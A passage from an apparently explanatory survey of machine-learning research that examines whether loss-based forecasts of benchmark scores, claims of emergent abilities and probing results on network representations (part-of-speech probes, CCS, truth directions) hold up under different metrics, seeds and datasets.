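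A third difference, on BoolQ, has a simpler explanation. BoolQ showed no trend in *DataDecide*, whose models covered only a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared across the wider range in the first study. So at least one apparent failure came from having too little data to see the pattern. The comparison excludes a tenth task, SIQA, because the software used in the first study shipped with a wrong answer key.

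All the evidence comes from two projects, which may share biases that Lourie, Hu and Cho did not notice. This matters little for the reversals, since one counterexample is enough to show that a trend does not always carry over. It matters more for the 39% figure, which comes from a single project. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods might make these forecasts reliable.

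### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached a more encouraging result. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. For a given set of training data, the two are related by a shifted power law:

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

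The two E terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach. Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained models with one feature changed and checked whether they still fell on the original curve. Changing the model's size, the length of text it processes at once or the optimizer settings made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or the architecture usually moved the curve slightly, while changing the training data moved it a lot.

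They also compared two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba, after about 8 billion tokens of training. All the models in the table have about 420 million parameters, and the losses are averages over five text collections and five tests.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
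| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, but their losses on the correct answers differ by 0.74. Swapping Llama for Mamba changes the loss on correct answers by at most 0.16. But more than four-fifths of the 0.74 difference comes from MMLU, and the model trained on C4 was slightly better on HellaSwag, so which data look better depends on the task.

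Loss on the correct answer doesn't determine accuracy, which also depends on how the model rates the wrong answers. One set of Mamba models followed the power law for this loss on ARC-Challenge, a science test, but never beat random guessing.

In a 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues checked accuracy itself, varying model size, training length and architecture while keeping the training data fixed. On each task the models fell along a single curve, though some curves were noisy or changed direction. Pre-norm and post-norm models also shared a curve. The models had at most 268 million parameters, so on hard tests such as MMLU they may have agreed only because they all scored at chance.

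There are also exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that some published Llama models did not fit the team's curves, possibly because those models used the same parameters for reading and predicting tokens.

### Why both sides can be right

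The two studies changed different things and tested whether different properties stayed stable. Lourie, Hu and Cho changed the validation text, the training data and the test format, and asked whether the curve kept a shape simple enough to extrapolate. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the model while keeping the data and the test fixed, and asked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Models can all fall on the same curve even if it bends in unexpected places and so can't be extrapolated.

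Developers choosing between two architectures to train on the same data can usually go by the loss, even for tasks whose scores they cannot forecast. The architecture that reaches a given loss with less compute should also reach the abilities that come with that loss with less compute. But loss on one validation text can mislead developers who are choosing between two sets of training data.

One remedy is to use several losses. In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) forecast the loss on general text and on code separately, then trained a small neural network to predict scores from these losses. For models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on various mixtures of text and code, most forecasts were within 10%. That margin may still be too wide for choosing between mixtures with similar scores.

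Other methods drop the fixed curve or the intermediate loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained on published checkpoints to predict how scores develop. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families it was not trained on. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict scores directly from compute, with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. They found this extrapolates better than the two-step method, in which errors compound.

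### Forecasts made before training

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers already had the large model's score when they chose the formula, the tasks and the runs to include. Publishing the forecast before the large model exists rules out making these choices to fit the score.

Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the public description of one model in the Delphi suite, reports such a test. The developers registered a forecast for the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters, using 300 times less compute than its training took. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final value. For a later model with 129 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion at a time, they registered a forecast loss of 2.252. Liang's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reports that the finished model's loss was lower than the forecast.

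Both registered forecasts were of loss. Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, programming problems and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), but mentions registration only for the loss. The smaller Delphi models score close to chance, so the developers had to use other groups' models to fit the last step of the forecast, which predicts accuracy. This assumes that the fitted relation carries over between setups, which the CommonsenseQA comparison calls into question.

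van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get usable scores from the small models themselves. They gave the models varying amounts of help, for example by showing them part of a worked solution or by mixing in the predictions of a stronger model. More help acted much like more compute, so they could fit accuracy to both at once:

y = l + (u − l) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

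Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, l and u are the lowest and highest accuracy, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The full version also has a minimum score. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary test.

The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A standard curve fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its compute predicted a score 13 points too low, while the forecast that used hints from a stronger model came within 3 points. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the standard curve predicted almost 100% on a mathematics competition for a larger model that scored 12%. The forecast with hints missed by 3 points.

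Van Adrichem and colleagues' GSM8K forecasts for Delphi depended heavily on the seed. The forecasts missed by 10.2 points on average when the researchers used one run at each compute budget, and by 3.3 points when they averaged over all the available seeds, usually three per budget. The largest model had only one run, so some of the remaining error may be due to chance in that run. The researchers also chose the form of the law after looking at results from all the models, including those it was supposed to predict, so it could be less accurate for a model that nobody has trained yet.

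## Are sudden jumps in ability real?

On some tasks, scores stay near the level of random guessing as models grow and then climb steeply, so it is hard to predict from small models what larger ones can do. Some researchers think that larger models gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Others think that the metrics make gradual progress look sudden. A more recent explanation is that each training run either produces an ability or doesn't, and that the odds of success rise with scale. Good evidence supports all three explanations, on different tasks. Changing the metric removes many of the reported jumps but not all of them, and experiments with many random seeds show that the model size at which a jump appears depends partly on chance.

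### Abilities that appear above a certain size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of emergent abilities from published results. The table gives the scale at which some of them appeared.

| Task | Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 | 2.3 × 10²² |
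| MMLU, 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | Gopher | 280 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows that a failure can suggest the wrong cause. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was unsuitable. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar architecture and about eight times the compute.

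Wei and colleagues accepted that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. The researchers expected better training data to lower such thresholds.

Their graphs also have few points, because each point is one model. The largest version of GPT-3 used about 13 times as much compute as the next largest, which has 13 billion parameters, so steady improvement between the two would look like a jump.

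Wei and colleagues themselves raised the main objection, that a metric that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores had not moved. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer doesn't have several parts to get right. The loss also didn't predict the model size at which the score would start to rise.

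### Metrics that exaggerate gradual progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this objection into a general explanation. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has n tokens. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is:

exact-match score ≈ pⁿ

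For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, while the exact-match score rises about eightfold. With a per-token accuracy of 0.50, a model would get only one answer in 1,024 completely right. A test with 100 questions would usually give it a score of zero, and the ability would seem to be absent. (Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent. If a model's errors tend to fall in the same answers, more answers will be entirely correct than the formula predicts.)

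Multiple-choice accuracy can hide gradual progress in a similar way.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest size. They then scored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, and the improvement was smooth. When they wrote many more test questions, even the smallest model got some right.

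For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the results use those metrics, since popular metrics would account for many of the claims whatever the cause. Rescoring the same model is a more direct test, and when they rescored LaMDA with a continuous metric, its jumps disappeared.

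Researchers have also created jumps deliberately. They trained image classifiers whose accuracy rose smoothly with size, then gave credit only when a classifier got several images in a row right. Under this rule, the classifiers seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

The search for emergent abilities has a multiple-comparisons problem too. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, so there are nearly 90,000 combinations in which a jump could appear by chance. (The paper puts the number at about a million, which is more than its own figures give.)

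It is less clear how far this argument reaches. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more cautious and claims only that some of the reported jumps are mirages. Someone who needs correct sums also has a reason to use an all-or-nothing metric, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. For that person the jump in usefulness is real, even if the progress behind it was gradual. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether such an ability should still count as emergent.

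The metric argument does weaken the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump. If per-token accuracy improves steadily, researchers can extrapolate it and convert the result into an exact-match score, though forecasts of task scores from loss often fail for other reasons.

### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied that some jumps remain. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and another 28 models that were smaller or trained more briefly. They plotted scores on 12 tasks against loss instead of model size.

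On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. The other four tasks were exam questions and school mathematics problems, each in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which they began to rise. The three large models followed the same curve. On this account, an ability appears once the loss falls to a certain level, and a small model can reach that level by training on more text. This would explain how LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU.

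Du and colleagues also used two continuous metrics for the two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, which stayed flat and then rose at about the same loss as accuracy did. The other was the Brier score, the metric that had removed LaMDA's jumps. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

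The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. With four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 is right a quarter of the time. It scores 0 on those questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75 on every question. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, yet the second has half the Brier score of the first. An improvement therefore means little until the score falls below 0.75, which happened only after the loss passed the threshold.

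Du and colleagues raised the same objection to the LaMDA result. They had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the Brier scores, but if they guessed correctly, only the largest model did better than chance on the four tasks shown. A smooth curve can therefore be as misleading as one with a sudden jump, if most of it lies in a range where the models do no better than chance.

This is good evidence that accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring did not create the threshold on the two exams. It is weaker evidence for a sudden change inside the models, because scores rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. For the mathematics problems, Du and colleagues reported only exact match.

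The threshold may also depend on the format of the questions. The models that Madaan and colleagues trained could not use MMLU's lettered options but beat chance when scored on the text of each answer. Du and colleagues did not test whether their threshold would remain if models were scored that way.

### Two clusters of runs

Nearly all of these studies trained each model once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times and found that scores on some tasks are bimodal, meaning that most runs either learn the task or fail.

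An invented example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose that at every model size, a failed run scores 5% and a successful run scores 90%, and that larger models succeed more often.

| Share of runs that succeed | Mean score (%) | Most common score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 39 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 5 and 90 equally |
| 0.6 | 56 | 90 |

As the success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the mean score rises steadily from 30.5% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually see a score close to the most common one, and so will probably report a sudden jump.

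For their main task, addition, Zhao and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, which requires a method that works on longer numbers than those in the training data. They varied the number and width of the layers, and trained 200 models with different seeds at each size. As in the invented example, the most common score shot up at a certain size, while the mean score and the share of runs that scored above 20% rose more gradually.

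One change was abrupt. High-scoring runs first appeared when the models had three layers, or when each layer had two attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens). Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. It was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated how large a model needs to be.

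In a second task, counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per model size. With the same data and settings, they could pick some seeds whose scores rose almost in a straight line with size and others whose scores jumped. The same seed gives unrelated initial parameters in a larger model, so each curve is a series of separate draws. It jumps where a draw from the successful cluster follows one from the failed cluster.

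Over one range of widths, wider models also did worse on average on the counting task because fewer runs succeeded. The successful runs kept improving with width. The same effect may explain some of the other cases where scores fall and then recover as models grow, though nobody has trained enough large models to check.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether exact match had created the clusters. They replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over all answers. They chose the worst token because an average over 40 digits would hide a single wrong digit. The scores still formed two clusters.

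### Exam questions and grammar

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced the parameters of its last attention layer and its output head (the final layer, which makes the prediction) with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with new random values each time.

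| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Result on the MMLU test |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most models scored close to 0% |
| 10% | One cluster close to 0%, another at 25% or higher |
| More than 20% | All 80 models scored around 25% or higher |

Random guessing gives 25%, but the models in the lower cluster scored 0% because they did not produce an answer in the required format. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether a damaged model relearns to answer multiple-choice questions in that format, and only scores above 25% show any recovered knowledge.

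A larger version of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored at or above chance in every run on the 10% mixture. (The paper reports 80 runs per mixture for this model in one place and 20 in another.) More exam data and a larger model both made success more reliable.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the answers instead of accuracy. On the 10% mixture, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the models formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). On the 5% mixture, the loss also showed clusters among the poor models, which all had about the same low accuracy. But the training loss formed one smooth hump across the 80 models, so the clusters were specific to the exam.

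The main limitation is that all 80 models started from the same original training run, with only the last attention layer and the output head set to random values. Models trained from scratch would also differ in their earlier layers, and they might form more clusters, fewer, or none. The experiment is evidence that two clusters can occur in a real language model, but we can infer little about ordinary training from the success rates.

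A grammar experiment avoided this problem by training small models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so the question begins with "Does", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb begins with "Doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules, so only the test questions could show which one a model had learned.

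Models with three layers had scores clustered around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. A larger model could do much worse than a typical small one because it consistently applied the wrong rule.

The odds of success can also change suddenly. Zhao and colleagues increased the share of sentences that favour the correct rule, and mean accuracy over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to about 80% when that share reached 10%. The jump remained after averaging over seeds, but testing more closely spaced shares might have shown a smoother rise.

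Scores on broad benchmarks rarely split into clusters, since models that differ only in random seed tend to have similar average scores. Clusters seem more likely on tasks that depend on one rule or skill, such as carrying a digit or answering in the right format.

### When an ability appears during training

If success depends on luck, something must happen in the successful runs that doesn't happen in the others. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in the *PolyPythias* runs, ten at each of five model sizes. They used the saved checkpoints to find roughly when an ability appeared.

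The tasks were simple ones, such as repeating a string, continuing a numbered list or working out which of two people receives something. A run counted as having acquired the ability at the first checkpoint where the correct token was the model's most likely prediction. On the repetition task, this happened at widely different times in runs of the same size. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned earlier on average.

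This fits the two clusters. If an ability appears at a random time and training always stops at the same step, some runs will stop before it appears. When the ability typically appears earlier in larger models, more of their runs succeed.

The change was also sudden on a continuous metric. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so "sudden" here means in less than 1% of training.

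Baherwani and colleagues attribute the jumps to changes in attention. When a model processes a token, each attention head weights every earlier token, and these weights, called an attention pattern, determine how much information the head takes from each one. To repeat a string, for example, one head may need to attend to the previous token and another to the earlier place where the same token occurred. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump and had clear patterns of this kind afterwards.

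That is only a correlation, so they tested it by intervention. They ran the last checkpoint before the jump on the same prompt, but replaced the attention patterns of some heads with those from the next checkpoint, without changing any parameters. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads gave the older checkpoint most of the increase in the probability of the correct answer, so the rest of the model could already use the information once the heads supplied it. Replacing the pattern of a single head did much less, so the ability depended on several heads.

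The size of this effect is probably somewhat overstated, because Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads that helped most on that same prompt. They found further support in small models trained on artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern. In one task, each cell in a row depends on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the models had learned nothing after 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct pattern, the models learned almost at once. The delay before learning was longer for longer rows, which suggests that the models spend most of it finding which cells to attend to.

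The time at which an ability arrives also depends on the prompt. Within a single run, the model learned to repeat different strings at different times. All ten runs with 410 million parameters passed the main test, but only seven could repeat every string tested. On average, the important heads overlapped between prompts about five times as much as chance would predict, but in one run the overlap was barely above chance. The claim that a model has learned to copy is therefore less stable than the claim that it can copy a particular string. The study covers only elementary skills in models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

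### Smooth averages and a shared order

Differences between prompts help explain how sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve. If a model learns to answer each of a benchmark's 1,000 questions suddenly, but at different times, its total score rises gradually.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports something similar for the loss. The researchers split the changes in loss into components and grouped examples that behaved alike. Some groups, such as sentences where the model must predict "to" or "from" after a clause, improved suddenly on one component while their ordinary loss fell smoothly. In other cases, two groups moved in opposite directions, so their changes would partly cancel out in an average. But the jumps appear only after this decomposition, so they too depend on an analysis choice.

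Although the timing is random, the order in which abilities appear is more stable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then facts and translation, and finally tasks with several steps. The rank correlation between the orders for each pair of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81.

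This result holds only for one definition of when an ability appears. Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once accuracy passed a fixed level, such as 80%. When they instead set the level as a share of each model's own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They reasonably prefer the fixed level because a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being able to do the task. All the tasks are also scored by exact match, so part of the common order may reflect which tasks have longer answers.

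Liu and colleagues compared different models rather than seeds of one model. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) adds a small test with three seeds at each of six model sizes. The step at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but in every case the models learned easy tasks early and hard tasks late.

### What a single curve can show

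If a researcher in the invented example trains one small model, with a success rate of 0.3, and one large model, with a success rate of 0.6, four results are possible.

| Small model | Large model | Probability | What the researcher would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.42 | The ability emerges with scale |
| Fails | Fails | 0.28 | Neither size has the ability |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.18 | Both sizes have the ability |
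| Succeeds | Fails | 0.12 | Scale destroys the ability |

All of these conclusions are wrong, and the one most likely to be drawn describes a change in the odds as a threshold. Adding more sizes with one run each would not solve the problem, because jumps in the curve could come from either the sizes or the seeds.

A single successful run shows that a model of that size can learn the task from that data, but a single failure shows much less. If 30% of runs succeed, it takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and if only 5% succeed, it takes 59. So if developers train one model and it lacks a dangerous skill, that is weak evidence that models of that size can't acquire it.

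Researchers can check the metric without training anything, as long as they have kept the models' outputs and probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, separating easy from difficult questions, varying the prompts and removing the solved examples from them. It also suggests looking for internal measures that change before the score does. Researchers need extra seeds only if a jump survives all these checks, to find out whether it would appear at the same size in another run.

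Even if a jump appears across different metrics and seeds, it may not reflect a sudden change in how the model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this as an open question. The experiments that copy attention patterns between checkpoints are among the few that address it directly, but so far they cover only a few simple skills.

For tasks with two clusters, Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the probability that a run succeeds separately from the score of a successful run. Either can improve with scale while the other stays the same, but an average over three or four seeds mixes them.

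## Do claims about what a network represents hold up?

Researchers also make claims about what a network represents, such as that a certain layer contains the part of speech of every word, or that a model has an internal direction for truth. These claims can change even if nobody retrains the model, because they depend on how researchers read its activations. There are three claims to test: that a classifier can decode the information, that the information lies along the same direction in different data, and that the model uses it. The first claim usually holds up when researchers test it again. A direction found in one dataset often fails in another, and evidence that the model uses the information depends heavily on the method.

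### How a probe works

Researchers start with a trained model, whose parameters they leave alone, and a set of labelled examples. To look for truth, they might collect statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" and label each one true or false. They run the model on every statement and save the activations at one layer and one token, which gives a list h of perhaps several thousand numbers. They train a classifier to predict the label from h on most of the statements and test it on the rest. The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

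p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability p that the statement is true. Moving h along w raises p, so people call w a "truth direction". A more flexible probe, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small neural network with its own hidden units.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the reasons to doubt the common assumption that a high probe score shows the model encodes the property and a low score shows it doesn't. The score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. An accuracy of 87.8% means little without a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label or probing a copy of the model with random parameters. Probes on random copies can do surprisingly well, since even random calculations preserve a lot of information about the input.

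### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag in every sentence. Because these tags are random, a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

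| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags equally well, but the large MLP was almost as accurate on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

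Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0).

Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags don't behave like language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same tag in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it was the worst probe tested, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed for a random task.

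A control is most useful when it can use the same shortcut that the probe might be using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels, shuffled among activations from the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by averages of 0.28 and 0.26 for the two models.

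### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels from the activations. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

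But Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start. In the simpler of their two methods, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe. Both of them train a probe on those labels and use it for the next portion, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels and a first portion of t₁ labels, the total is:

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label), summed over all later labels

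A regular pattern gives a short code because the probe learns it from few examples, while random tags give a long one. The table shows the results for ELMo, with codelengths in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single words, no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
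| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at layer 0. In eight of them, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but codelength separated the two correctly in all ten.

Accuracy also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently depending on the probe's seed. With one seed the scores were 97.48% and 97.31%, and with another they were 97.38% and 97.48%. Codelength ranked layer 1 first with all five seeds. (Changing the language model's own seed made little difference to probe scores in *PolyPythias*.)

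However, the stable answer from codelength conflicts with the one from selectivity, which favours layer 2. Codelength measures how easily a probe can learn the real tags, while selectivity also depends on how hard it is for a probe to memorise random tags. Running more seeds won't settle which measure should define the layer that best represents parts of speech.

### Finding truth without labels

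Truth is harder to label than parts of speech, particularly if a model contains information that people don't have. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

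They add "Yes" to each question to make one text and "No" to make another, and save the model's activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

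The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, if p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of those datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looked like evidence that the model still represented the truth even though its answers got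 worse.

The argument assumes that few features other than truth satisfy the consistency requirement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. Let h be 1 for questions that have some arbitrary feature and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of:

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

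So the loss can't distinguish truth from any other feature. The proof doesn't show that training will find a probe for some other feature, or even that a linear probe could compute that feature, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They used Chinchilla to judge whether movie reviews were positive, and trained 50 probes with different seeds for each set-up.

In one experiment, half the prompts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the others with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. The CCS probes' results formed two clusters, and a substantial number of probes detected "Banana" with 100% accuracy. In another experiment, each prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a different task, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms,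 but almost half the probes still learned her views on the examples those views affected.

The language model was the same throughout, so the clusters came entirely from the probe's seed. Burns and colleagues train each probe ten times and keep the one with the lowest loss, but this doesn't rule out a probe for the wrong feature if that probe can have an equally low loss. Inserted words are an artificial test, but real datasets also have prominent features besides truth, and without labels it is hard to tell which feature a probe detects.

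### Is there one truth direction?

Training a probe on labels keeps it from learning "Banana", but not from learning other features that correlate with truth in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not", and Marks and Tegmark (2023) took up this problem in *The Geometry of Truth*.

One possible reason is that the probes had learned to detect probable text. Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 models using simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers. In the largest model, the truth of statements like "The city of Paris is in France" correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model assigned them. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detects probability will therefore look like a truth probe until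 someone tests it on negations.

Training on statements together with their opposites weakens this shortcut, and made the probes transfer better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets. These results are good evidence that the larger models represent something more general than probability. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that it could still be something close to truth, such as what people commonly believe, because their statements were all uncontroversial.

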